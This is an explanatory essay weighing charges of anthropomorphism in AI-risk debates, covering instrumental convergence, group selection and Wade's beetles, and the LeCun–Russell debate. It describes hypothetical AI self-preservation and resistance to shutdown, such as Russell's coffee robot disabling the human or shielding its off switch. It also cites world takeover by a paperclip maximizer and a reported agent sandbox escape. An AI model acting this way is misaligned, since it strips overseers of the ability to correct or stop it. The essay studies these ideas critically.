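# Anthropomorphic optimism: is it a human projection to expect a modest, cooperative or contented AI?

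## What are the charge of anthropomorphism and the counter-charge?

Anthropomorphism means predicting a non-human thing by assuming, without further reason, that it works as a human does. A customer who complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate is anthropomorphizing it, though harmlessly. In arguments about the future of artificial intelligence, optimists and pessimists accuse each other of anthropomorphism. Pessimists think a highly capable AI would probably, by default, seek power against human interests, and optimists think it probably would not.

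Many optimists charge that pessimists project evolved human drives onto machines. They argue that people want to dominate because dominance helped their ancestors reproduce, and that computers have no such ancestry. Pessimists counter that optimists make the same projection when they expect a machine to be modest, cooperative or content because people often are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and a leading pessimist, named this error in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008).

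### The charge

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun bring the charge against the film plot in which a computer such as HAL or Skynet resolves to survive at any cost, and therefore to rule. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but does not provide the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals by wiring survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also happened to be a good route to social dominance, so people confuse it with the urge to dominate. But intelligence no more produces that urge than horns do. Zador and LeCun conclude that because AI systems did not come through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct,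 their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun also draw comparisons with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The elephants are reasonable evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but they are no evidence about what a machine would be like, since natural selection shaped the peaceful females as well as the aggressive males. Picturing AI as something like a female elephant still models it on an evolved animal.

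Zador and LeCun's conclusion that robots will remain under our command also doesn't follow from the absence of a survival instinct alone. It requires two further assumptions, both of which pessimists dispute: that designers can give a system the goals they intend, and that those goals won't themselves give it a reason to take control.

The two sides disagree less about the instincts themselves than their accusations suggest. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich propose "biomorphism" as perhaps the better word for the mistake of projecting these instincts onto AI. It does seem better, because a hunger for dominance is common among evolved creatures, not peculiar to humans. Yudkowsky had made much the same point years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which spends several pages on what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A human would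 hit back without thinking, whereas a young AI would more likely conclude that it should not stand there next time. Retaliation is a complex adaptation that does not appear in source code by itself. Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of selfishness, and even of the sense of having a central self that others might attack.

But a footnote to the same discussion describes a traffic-control AI that might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. The AI has no grudge or ambition. Its goal is to keep traffic moving, and it doesn't recognize that running people over is bad.

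### How a machine without instincts might still seek power

Pessimists rely on three concepts to turn the traffic controller into a general argument. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom. Zador and LeCun have little reason to object, since their own distinction between means and goals is nearly the same.

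A *consequentialist agent* is a system that chooses actions by how well their expected results serve its goals. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist only about the board. Humans can reason this way across domains. For example, a person could choose a chess move to win a game, and so win a tournament, so that they can use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

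*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to survive and to gain resources and control. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible shares no final goal with one that wants as many cheesecakes as possible. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment beneath the 2008 essay, both want to survive and to capture all the resources in the universe, and each would prefer the other dead.

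Bostrom tries to keep psychology out of the argument that a machine would seek to survive. Nobody would say that people have a *drive* to fill out their tax returns. They do it, whatever else they want from life, because not doing it leads to trouble that interferes with their other goals. A machine might likewise preserve itself only because surviving helps it reach its goal, such as counting grains of sand. If so, the charge of anthropomorphism against the pessimist fails, because the argument requires only that the machine have a goal and the ability to plan, not a survival instinct.

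Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, replies that expecting an AI to preserve itself in order to achieve its goals is also projection, and that the word "goal" obscures this. He argues that an evolved creature's goals persist across every situation it meets, whereas a program's goal is narrow and lapses when the program stops. A chess engine doesn't resist being unplugged, even though it can't checkmate anyone while unplugged. If designers give AIs only conditional, time-limited goals that are always subject to further instructions, he argues, the reasoning towards self-preservation has no basis.

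Bostrom's own account allows for this, since it begins from an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. The two philosophers therefore disagree largely about which systems people will build, and whether the useful ones can do without long-range goals. Arbital's discouraging answer is that the ability to plan towards an outcome is so closely tied to what would make advanced AI worth having that it would be hard to remove while keeping the AI useful. That may be wrong, but a person could hold either view without anthropomorphizing AI.

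### The counter-charge

The counter-charge starts from the optimists' own premise that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, which a machine did not inherit. If natural selection gave humans that urge, it also gave them kindness, a sense of fairness and the capacity to feel that they have had enough, so by the same reasoning a machine did not inherit those either. Someone who expects a clever AI to be considerate only because clever people can be considerate is also projecting human traits onto it.

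Nate Soares, another leading pessimist, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children than less kind siblings did, presumably by forming alliances and winning trust more easily. But an agent could also win trust by keeping up a long record of honesty, or by having a mind that its partners can inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. People investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out, but a different kind of mind could estimate what a piece of information is likely to be worth and seek it for that reason, without feeling any pleasure.

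These arguments establish that a mind can be capable without being kind or curious in the human way, but not that any given AI will lack kindness. Soares says explicitly that he has not proved that AIs will have no empathy. The pessimists have further arguments about how likely kind AIs are.

### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Elsewhere in the supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* pairs anthropomorphism with an opposite error. Mechanomorphism is thinking of an AI as a "mere machine" and so expecting it to be rigid and stupid. Yudkowsky and Soares find both errors among people who agree with them. Some of these people fear that AIs will resent having worked hard without pay and will take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to destroy humanity, but they reject this argument because it assumes, without justification, that the AI would have the circuitry that makes humans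 vengeful.

They are equally critical of the story in which an AI blindly follows its orders until the work kills everyone, never knowing that people wanted something different. That story treats the AI like a runaway lawnmower, but an AI good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. The worry is that it would not care. *The Matrix* combines the two mistakes, because its machines are cold and logical and are therefore disgusted by human emotion, even though disgust is itself a human emotion.

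Their longest example is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when he was world chess champion, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous, since a machine would always remain a machine. On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match against an early version of IBM's Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn to do long-term damage to Kasparov's pawn structure, the sort of move he believed no computer could find. Kasparov lost that game but won the match by giving the machine nothing concrete to calculate towards. He thought he had a few years left before a computer would beat him in a match, but Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

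Deep Blue had no intuitive feel for a loose pawn structure, but it searched so many positions that its choice of moves reflected the consequences of one anyway. It also had no passion for chess, though a rising human player would be badly held back without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kasparov had imagined a human player with parts of the mind missing, so even his scepticism about machines was based on the human mind.

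Kasparov's mistake is good evidence that a machine can do what a human faculty does by very different means. But the dispute over power-seeking is about motive, and his mistake is no evidence of what a machine will want. Deep Blue beat the best player alive and wanted nothing for itself, which fits an optimist's view at least as well as a pessimist's. Yudkowsky and Soares are more useful when they propose reasoning from how people make a given AI and how it behaves, a rule that applies to pessimists as well as optimists.

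### Modesty, cooperation and contentment

Optimists do not all expect the same thing of AI. Some, including Zador and LeCun, expect *modesty*, which is having no wish to lead or to rule. This is easy to defend because nobody has to explain why a machine lacks an instinct. But it may give little reassurance. The paperclip maximizer is entirely modest in this sense, since it has no interest in status, yet it would take over the world to get metal for paperclips.

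Expecting *cooperation*, meaning regard for others, requires more explanation, because someone has to say how that regard got into the machine. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists among other hopes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that the right thing is to help everyone flourish, and that it would still value humans as trading partners. Only the hope about flourishing involves regard, since a trader may cooperate only for as long as it benefits from the trade.

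*Contentment* means wanting little. In Human Progress, Boudry imagines an intelligence that "simply sits there, understanding without striving". His essay *What Does AI Want?* quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan as saying that a superintelligent AI would do nothing but wait for input. In the comments on that essay, readers objected by citing a recent incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That agent was not idle, but an agent may pursue an assigned task recklessly without wanting anything beyond it. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. A very lazy person seems safe to be around until they see a chance to create a hard-working servant who will do all their future work.

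An AI could be modest, cooperative or contented without being all three. A contented AI might care about nobody. An AI that cared a great deal about people might want enormous changes on their behalf and might insist on taking charge to get them, which would make it cooperative but neither modest nor content. People perhaps imagine the three qualities together in a machine because they often go together in agreeable humans.

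### The question of symmetry

If we can't assume human aggression in a machine, we also can't simply assume human restraint, meaning a disposition not to take an available gain at others' expense. Bostrom's distinction between evolved and artificial minds rules out both assumptions. An intelligent alien from a social species might well show in-group loyalty, resentment of free-riders and some concern for its reputation, because we can expect those motives in evolved social creatures, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them, even slightly.

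But anthropomorphism means assuming a likeness to people without further reason, and both sides give further reasons. Pessimists cite instrumental convergence, an argument that derives power-seeking from goals and planning and doesn't depend on AI resembling people. Among optimists, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which intelligent breeders decide what survives and can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression. Either argument may be weak, but neither is anthropomorphism, and calling it that doesn't answer it. The two sides are in the same position if they merely assume a likeness, but their arguments may not be equally strong, since one disposition could be easy to derive for a machine and the other hard.

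It would not be projection to expect human restraint, or human aggression, from a digital mind that engineers copied directly from a human brain. Bostrom allows that such a mind might inherit the motives of the original, though he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them.

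## Where does the idea of anthropomorphic optimism come from?

Yudkowsky named anthropomorphic optimism in an essay posted on 4 August 2008. He used the term for expecting a non-human process to choose the outcome that a human would prefer. The essay is mostly about a mistake that some biologists made before 1966 about how natural selection would act on hungry predators, and AI is only "a fairly heavy subtext". Yudkowsky uses the biologists as evidence that trained scientists can be anthropomorphically optimistic without noticing, so the accuracy of his account matters. The account is mostly correct, but its most memorable detail is wrong.

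### Predators that limit their own breeding

If foxes breed as fast as they can, they may eat all the rabbits and then starve. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), which gives the background to his later essay on anthropomorphic optimism, Yudkowsky recalls that the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, along with Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others, thought predators avoided this by voluntarily restraining their breeding. (The foxes and rabbits are only an illustration, as Yudkowsky says he forgets which species the argument was really about.) Wynne-Edwards's claim went well beyond predators. In *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) describes it as the view that animals had widely evolved to sacrifice some of their reproduction so that the local group would not outgrow what its environment could support.

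*Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997), a set of lecture notes for biology students, explains the reasoning behind group selection, in which traits become common because the groups that have them last longer or multiply faster than others. A group that strips its food supply dies out, while a group whose members hold back survives. If restraint is inherited, more and more of the surviving groups will have it, even though each animal that holds back leaves fewer offspring than it could have. The idea was plausible, and Darwin had used a version of it to explain human morality (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Altruism and Group Selection*). He thought a tribe with many brave and loyal members would defeat its rivals, although he also saw that the bravest men would often die without children.

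But foxes that hold back don't get to keep the rabbits they spare. Those rabbits can be eaten by the cubs of foxes that did not hold back, and there are more of those cubs. So a single unrestrained fox in a restrained group will leave more descendants than its neighbours, and its habits will spread. Sinervo adds that individuals reproduce far faster than whole groups die out or replace one another, which gives cheats many generations to take over before their group suffers. John Maynard Smith attacked group selection in a 1964 paper and George Williams in a 1966 book, which is presumably why Yudkowsky dates the end of the error to 1966.

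None of this makes restraint impossible. Yudkowsky says that the scenario was "possible but very difficult", and gives a condition for it. A gene for restraint can spread only if

C / B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal that practises it, B is what the animal's neighbours gain from it, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour. A "neighbour" here is any animal that benefits from the restraint. If every group contains the same mixture of restrained and unrestrained foxes, F_ST is zero and no benefit, however large, is enough. If every group consists wholly of one kind or wholly of the other, F_ST is one, and any benefit greater than the cost will do.

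If F_ST is 0.05, then C/B must be less than 0.05, so B must be more than twenty times C. A fox that gives up one cub must enable its neighbours to raise more than twenty extra cubs by doing so. The rabbits that one cub would have eaten would not normally support that many, though they might if they made the difference between a famine and no famine. For full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5, a gain of more than two cubs would be enough.

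William Hamilton published a rule of the same form in 1964, for altruism between relatives. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule is better understood as the proportion of variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Family ties are only one way to raise that proportion, which supports Yudkowsky's use of the condition for foxes that are not close kin.

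Yudkowsky cites a simulation to show how demanding the condition is. Altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, and an entirely altruistic group is twice as fit as an entirely selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Under these assumptions, which are fairly favorable to altruism, altruists and selfish animals coexist. But if the groups have 50 members, or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%, selfishness takes over completely. If the benefit to the group is half as large, selfish animals make up all or most of the population. If the reduction in fitness exceeds 10%, group selection works only when groups have about five members.

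Sinervo's notes include a case from wild mice in which groups are that small. A male mouse with one copy of a gene variant called the t-allele passes it on in 85–95% of his sperm instead of the usual half, so the variant spreads quickly. But a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should settle at a frequency of 0.70, but its actual frequency in wild populations was 0.36. Mice live in small breeding groups, usually with two males. When both males are sterile, the group dies out and its copies of the variant are lost. Selection between groups can evidently be strong in nature, though these mice are not restraining themselves.

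According to Yudkowsky, the mathematics did less to discredit Wynne-Edwards's theory than the observation that the predators in question did not restrain their breeding, and that predator and prey populations crash all the time. David Sloan Wilson, Michael Wade and several others revived group selection in the mid-1970s in a different, more mathematical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it gradually became a dominant view among philosophers of science, while explanations centred on genes still dominate evolutionary biology. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a 2013 study of quail, lists the conditions that favour group selection: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no survivors from groups that fail. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation.

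Yudkowsky acknowledges the revival of group selection, but it does not show that the biologists in his example were right. Goodnight has spent his career on group selection and thinks it is stronger than the classical models imply, yet even he counts Wynne-Edwards's explanation of population control among the "dismal failures".

### How a preference becomes a prediction

Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to the way people look for solutions. If a tribe expected a food shortage, somebody might propose that every couple stop at one child. Nobody would propose that every couple have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat other people's, especially the girls. The tribe wouldn't even consider that plan, just as people don't consider chewing off their own toes. Yudkowsky describes the brain as a search process that saves effort by going straight to options that rank high in its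 own preferences and never formulating the rest.

That works well when the person who thinks of the options also chooses among them. It goes wrong when something else chooses, because how an option ranks depends on what is choosing. Natural selection favours one gene over another only in the sense that the first leaves more copies, and by that measure a fox that breeds freely and eats its neighbours' young does better than one that holds back. Yudkowsky guesses that the two habits would be about equally simple as mutations, so there is no reason to expect the gentler one to evolve first. But a biologist who wonders what might keep foxes from starving is thinking with a human brain, so voluntary restraint comes to mind at once, cannibalism doesn't, and the biologist can easily assume that there are no other options.

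If the biologist then said "I would design foxes to hold back, so evolution will too", colleagues would spot the flaw immediately. Yudkowsky thinks the error survives because hardly anyone says this. People who hear that evolution doesn't work as they do usually keep their conclusion and look for a reason why evolution, by its own methods and criteria, would produce the same result. Group selection supported the same conclusion with a completely different argument, that restrained foxes would outbreed the others because their groups would last.

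Yudkowsky traces this habit to politics. Our ancestors did better if they could persuade the tribe that what suited them also served everybody else, and people argue most persuasively for what they believe. So humans evolved to believe that other people's goals, properly understood, require the policy they themselves want. Such arguments can change what a tribe does, but they have no effect on which mutations spread.

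This last part is the most speculative. In a comment on the 2008 essay, Michael Vassar objected that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance, in which case sincerity should give a speaker little advantage. The objection may well be right, but the rest of the account doesn't depend on it, because people do rationalize, whatever the evolutionary reason.

Another reader pointed out that humans short of resources have found the ugly solution. They enslaved their neighbours instead of limiting their own families, made them work to feed the masters' children, and prevented them from having children. The reader accused Yudkowsky of anthropomorphic optimism about humans. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that such things would not occur to the reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human could think of them. He added that anthropomorphism usually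 means projecting the rich world's habits.

This is a fair reply, but it weakens the theory a little. If what comes to mind depends on where and when a person lives, then the human brain does not filter out ugly options simply because they are ugly. Tooby mentions the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who argued that cultural group selection had produced warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control. Harris was explaining existing practices, which is easier than predicting them, but his explanation was not wishful.

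Yudkowsky also offers little evidence that wishful thinking misled Wynne-Edwards. Neither essay quotes any of the biologists on why they believed what they did. Readers made this complaint in the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. One noted that elephants and lions have few young at a time compared with spiders and frogs, so a biologist could have started by observing that something limits breeding, without any aesthetic longing for harmony in nature. Yudkowsky answered that an animal may have few offspring because that produces the most survivors. For example, four large eggs can produce more adults than eight small ones. He said Williams had shown that apparent cases of restraint very closely matched what would be best for the individual.

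That answer shows that the biologists were wrong, but it doesn't show that they were wishful. They may simply have had a real pattern to explain and picked the wrong explanation. Their opponents had preferences as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historians who found that many British and American researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had come to associate altruism with conformity and totalitarianism, and to see conflicts of interest as healthy for a democracy. Those researchers would have found a theory of selfish individuals congenial, and about Wynne-Edwards they were right. (Whether exposing the biased origin of a belief does anything to refute it is a separate matter.)

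### Wade's flour beetles

Yudkowsky's strongest support for his diagnosis is an experiment on flour beetles, which he describes in both essays. Michael Wade reported it in 1976 in *Group Selections Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Wade created in the laboratory the extreme conditions that group selection needs, and repeatedly selected populations with few adults. The adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restraining their breeding. Yudkowsky calls this "massively obvious in retrospect", and says the group selectionists would have thought of it long before restraint if they had been trying to predict neutrally.

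Wade kept many separate populations of the red flour beetle and, every 37 days, chose whole populations to be the parents of the next set. In one treatment he chose the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. He also kept a control series, with no selection between populations, to see what selection among individuals would do by itself. Goodnight explains that Wade founded each new population from a single old one, instead of mixing beetles from several, so that differences between the lines could build up from one round to the next.

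Within three or four rounds, the selected populations differed greatly from the controls, at times by more than 200%. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, report that after nine rounds, or about eleven months, the populations Wade had selected for high numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20. Over the same period the controls fell from more than 200 adults to about 50, although Wade was not selecting them for small size. He attributed this decline to selection among individuals, and the high populations had kept up their numbers despite it.

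Wade then ran assays to find out what had changed in the beetles. He measured how many eggs they laid, their development time, their body weight and several kinds of cannibalism. The high populations did better than the controls on every trait that should increase numbers, except that their larvae were no less inclined to eat eggs. The low populations, on average, did at least as well as the controls on every trait, yet they had far fewer adults. Their adults ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than control adults did, and at about the same rates as adults from the high populations. The averages alone therefore show the opposite of Yudkowsky's version.

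But Wade solved the puzzle by looking at the low populations one by one. On five of the nine traits, they differed from each other by more than chance could easily explain. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. One serious weakness is enough to keep a population small, and because the weaknesses varied between populations, averaging across them hid the effect. Wade concluded that "there are many ways to achieve low population size".

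Goldsby and colleagues, who cite the experiment as background, write that cannibalism was higher where small populations were selected. That is true of some of the low populations in the 1976 paper but not of their average. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith retells the story in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) and says he does not see the result about female larvae in the paper Yudkowsky cites. Wade recorded the sex ratio of the pupae that survived cannibalism by adults. If the adults of some populations had been picking out females, the sex ratio in those populations should have differed from the rest, but it does not seem to have.

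So the detail about female young has no visible basis, and cannibalism was only one of several responses. Yudkowsky also went too far in saying that "of course" selection for small populations would not produce individuals that restrain their breeding. Some of the low populations laid fewer eggs, which is roughly what Wynne-Edwards would have hoped to see. This may not be restraint, since a beetle might also lay fewer eggs because it is unhealthy, and the assays can't distinguish the two. Still, laying fewer eggs is a fairly mild outcome compared with eating other beetles' young.

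The correction weakens Yudkowsky's example more than his argument. He was right that selection for low numbers can produce cannibals, and that a biologist who thought only of voluntary restraint would have missed it. There is also a good reason to expect cannibalism. A beetle that eats its rivals' eggs benefits, so selection among individuals and selection among populations both favour cannibalism, whereas a beetle that lays fewer eggs loses out to its neighbours. Yet the supposedly obvious prediction that the beetles would become cannibals is still wrong for many of the populations, so a vivid ugly outcome can make people overlook the alternatives as easily as a beautiful one can.

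Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the experiment. One argued, under the heading *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, that Wade's beetles prove group selection, because their numbers stayed low and how this happened makes no difference to the food supply. Someone replied that selection between groups had plainly worked on the beetles, but that Wynne-Edwards had claimed it would produce traits that harm the individual for the good of the group, and cannibalism does not harm the cannibal.

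### When selection does produce restraint

Yudkowsky's essays leave out the cases where selection between groups has made animals gentler. The clearest is an experiment by the animal breeder William Muir, which David Sloan Wilson describes in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Poultry farmers keep several hens to a cage, and Muir wanted hens that laid more eggs. He bred one line from the best layer in each cage and the other from all the hens in the most productive cages.

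When Muir bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, production fell. The top layer in a cage had often got there by suppressing her cage-mates, so he was selecting for aggression, and after six generations the hens were plucking and killing one another. When he selected whole cages instead, egg production rose by 160% in the same number of generations, and the hens were peaceful. The hens in each cage were sisters, which made it easier for restraint to spread, but this was true of both lines, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

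Goldsby and colleagues found something even closer to Wynne-Edwards's idea in a population of computer programs that copied themselves, mutated, and competed for space within 400 separate groups. A program ran faster if it did one of five logical tasks, and the hardest task gave the biggest increase in speed, so within each group there was pressure for every program to do that one. At regular intervals the experimenters compared groups five at a time and copied whichever group performed the widest variety of tasks. With this competition, groups ended up performing about 4.5 of the five tasks on average, compared with fewer than one without it.

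In the groups that contained several lineages, the programs with the most highly rewarded tasks limited their own reproduction, which allowed the other lineages to survive. Selection between groups produced this reproductive restraint, which also depended on keeping the groups apart, much as the F_ST condition would suggest. When 5% of offspring were born into a different group from their parent's, the average dropped from 4.5 tasks to 3.0, and at 20% it was 2.1.

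These results come from artificial conditions and don't support Wynne-Edwards's claim about wild animals, but they show that selection can produce restraint in hens and even in software. Whether it does depends on what the selector measures, which variants are available, and how much those who hold back share in the benefit. Muir's two lines started with the same kind of hen, and both were bred for the same goal of more eggs.

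A worried reader of the 2008 essay asked how anyone could escape a bias this general. Yudkowsky replied that bridges stay up, meaning that people can predict things reliably when their theory is precise enough. He added that people's vaguely optimistic arguments about how friendly their AI design will be "can be tossed out the window". The beetles support dismissing vague arguments, but they are no reason to ignore someone who can point to a specific mechanism like Muir's cages.

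## Which optimistic arguments does the counter-charge hit?

The counter-charge applies to one kind of inference, which optimists sometimes make, that a capable machine will probably show restraint because people often do. But many optimists argue that machines lack the evolved drives that make animals dangerous, that engineers will build deference in, or that people will keep selecting docile AI systems as they once selected docile dogs. These arguments may be wrong, but a pessimist needs a different objection to show it.

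### Human examples

LeCun told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans, and he mentioned Albert Einstein. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* that LeCun also wrote on Twitter that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, so "why would people feel threatened leading machines that are smarter than them?"

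LeCun's remark about Einstein is sound as far as it goes. One brilliant person without a wish to dominate refutes the claim that intelligence always brings that wish. It doesn't matter that the person is human, because the argument assumes nothing about machines.

The counter-charge hits LeCun's comparison with staff, because the comparison is a prediction about machines. Clever advisers mostly don't depose their bosses, but they have salaries, friends, reputations, a fear of prison and whatever loyalty evolution gave them. To conclude that clever machines won't depose anybody either, LeCun would have to show that the machines share whatever restrains the advisers. Even for humans, the comparison isn't entirely comforting, since coups usually come from people close to the leader.

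The counter-charge doesn't hit the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument, which is about what machines lack. The editor's introduction to an essay by Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes him as saying that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped the circuits that respond to testosterone in one species of primate, and he denies that intelligent systems in general must have anything of the kind. The charge would apply if he meant that we should picture AI as a gentler sort of person, because he would then be replacing one human model with another.

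### Missing drives

Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," so a machine that reasons well need not have the goals that natural selection gave to humans. Zador and LeCun make the same argument in Scientific American.

The counter-charge can't refute this, because it rests on the same premise. Yudkowsky had accepted that premise by 2001, when he titled a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* "Selfishness is an evolved trait".

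In the same chapter, Yudkowsky illustrates how little the optimists gain from this. He imagines someone who hates technology removing a gigabyte of memory from a traffic-control AI. The AI would not feel attacked, but it knows that it needs at least 512 gigabytes to model traffic well, so it would notice that the loss interferes with its work. The need to model traffic gives it a reason to want the memory back, even without a sense of self.

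The argument from missing drives therefore rules out one source of dangerous behavior but not others, such as instrumental convergence. In a 2008 paper that Boudry and Friederich quote, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used instrumental convergence to argue that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their builders explicitly prevented it. The same reasoning answers Pinker's remark about alpha males. An alpha male wants resources because they helped his ancestors have more offspring, but a machine with no interest in offspring could still want resources to pursue its goal. Picturing the machine as a peaceful female wouldn't help, because her needs level off once she has enough, while a machine's goal may have no such limit.

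Omohundro's "unless" is a concession, though. If builders can explicitly prevent the drive, optimists can reply that they will.

### Built-in deference

LeCun gave this reply in the same series of tweets. Evolution gave humans hardwired drives for dominance or submission, he wrote, and AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". On this view, a machine would defer because engineers built it to, and it need not resemble a loyal employee in any other way. The counter-charge doesn't apply to this argument, so a pessimist has to dispute that hardwiring submission would be so simple.

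LeCun had argued along these lines for years. In a half-joking Facebook post of 2016, he wrote that building a robot that could take over the world would take many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, objected that people were afraid of a machine that did what it was told, and that LeCun wrote as though they feared a malevolent one, which nobody Muehlhauser knew of did. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how an obedient machine could do harm. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. One of those variables may be something people care about, such as the safety of the pedestrians in Yudkowsky's traffic example.

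Russell and LeCun argued about this in 2019, in a Facebook thread under LeCun's link to the Scientific American article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. It began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the strongest form of the worry. Olds wrote that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would stop it from making money.

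Russell backed him up with a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent whose actions lead, with given probabilities, to new situations and rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the agent off. The agent has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

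Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button.

LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
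3. Designers would keep some way of adding new terms to the objective, much as education and law reshape the objectives of people.
4. Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine, built only to destroy the rogue one, would win every time, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The second answer works in Russell's example. If the designers deduct 2 points for switching off a human, pressing the button yields −1 instead of 1, and the robot leaves the human alone.

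Zador then questioned whether killing people was the optimal solution. He argued that humans might retaliate or build robots whose only purpose was to protect them, so attacking humans would be a risky way to get coffee. A robot powerful enough to ignore these risks would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that the killing was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

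The forcefield is the more serious problem for LeCun. A robot that loses points only for switching off humans would choose the forcefield if it could, since the forcefield carries no penalty and brings the expected reward back up to 1. The designers could then deduct points for forcefields, but they would also have to think of the next evasion. Richard Mallah made this objection in the thread, writing that there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective explicitly.

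LeCun thought this missed the point. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. The comparison is fair to engineers, who generally want their products to be safe, but Russell's robot, unlike a car, has a reason to disable its safeguards.

He also argued that a motive to dominate must be much weaker when it serves some other goal than when it is hardwired. As evidence, he cited the lack of domination behavior in orangutans, which aren't social animals. The counter-charge does apply here, as it did to the elephants in the article, because an orangutan can get most of what it wants without controlling other orangutans, and it doesn't calculate expected rewards as Russell's robot does.

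The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were out of line with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because people had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared.

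Both were right about Facebook. Competent engineers built in a bad objective, which counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid designers would. They also changed it later, as he said they would. But the software that ranked posts could not resist the change, so we can't infer from its history how well correction would work on a system that could.

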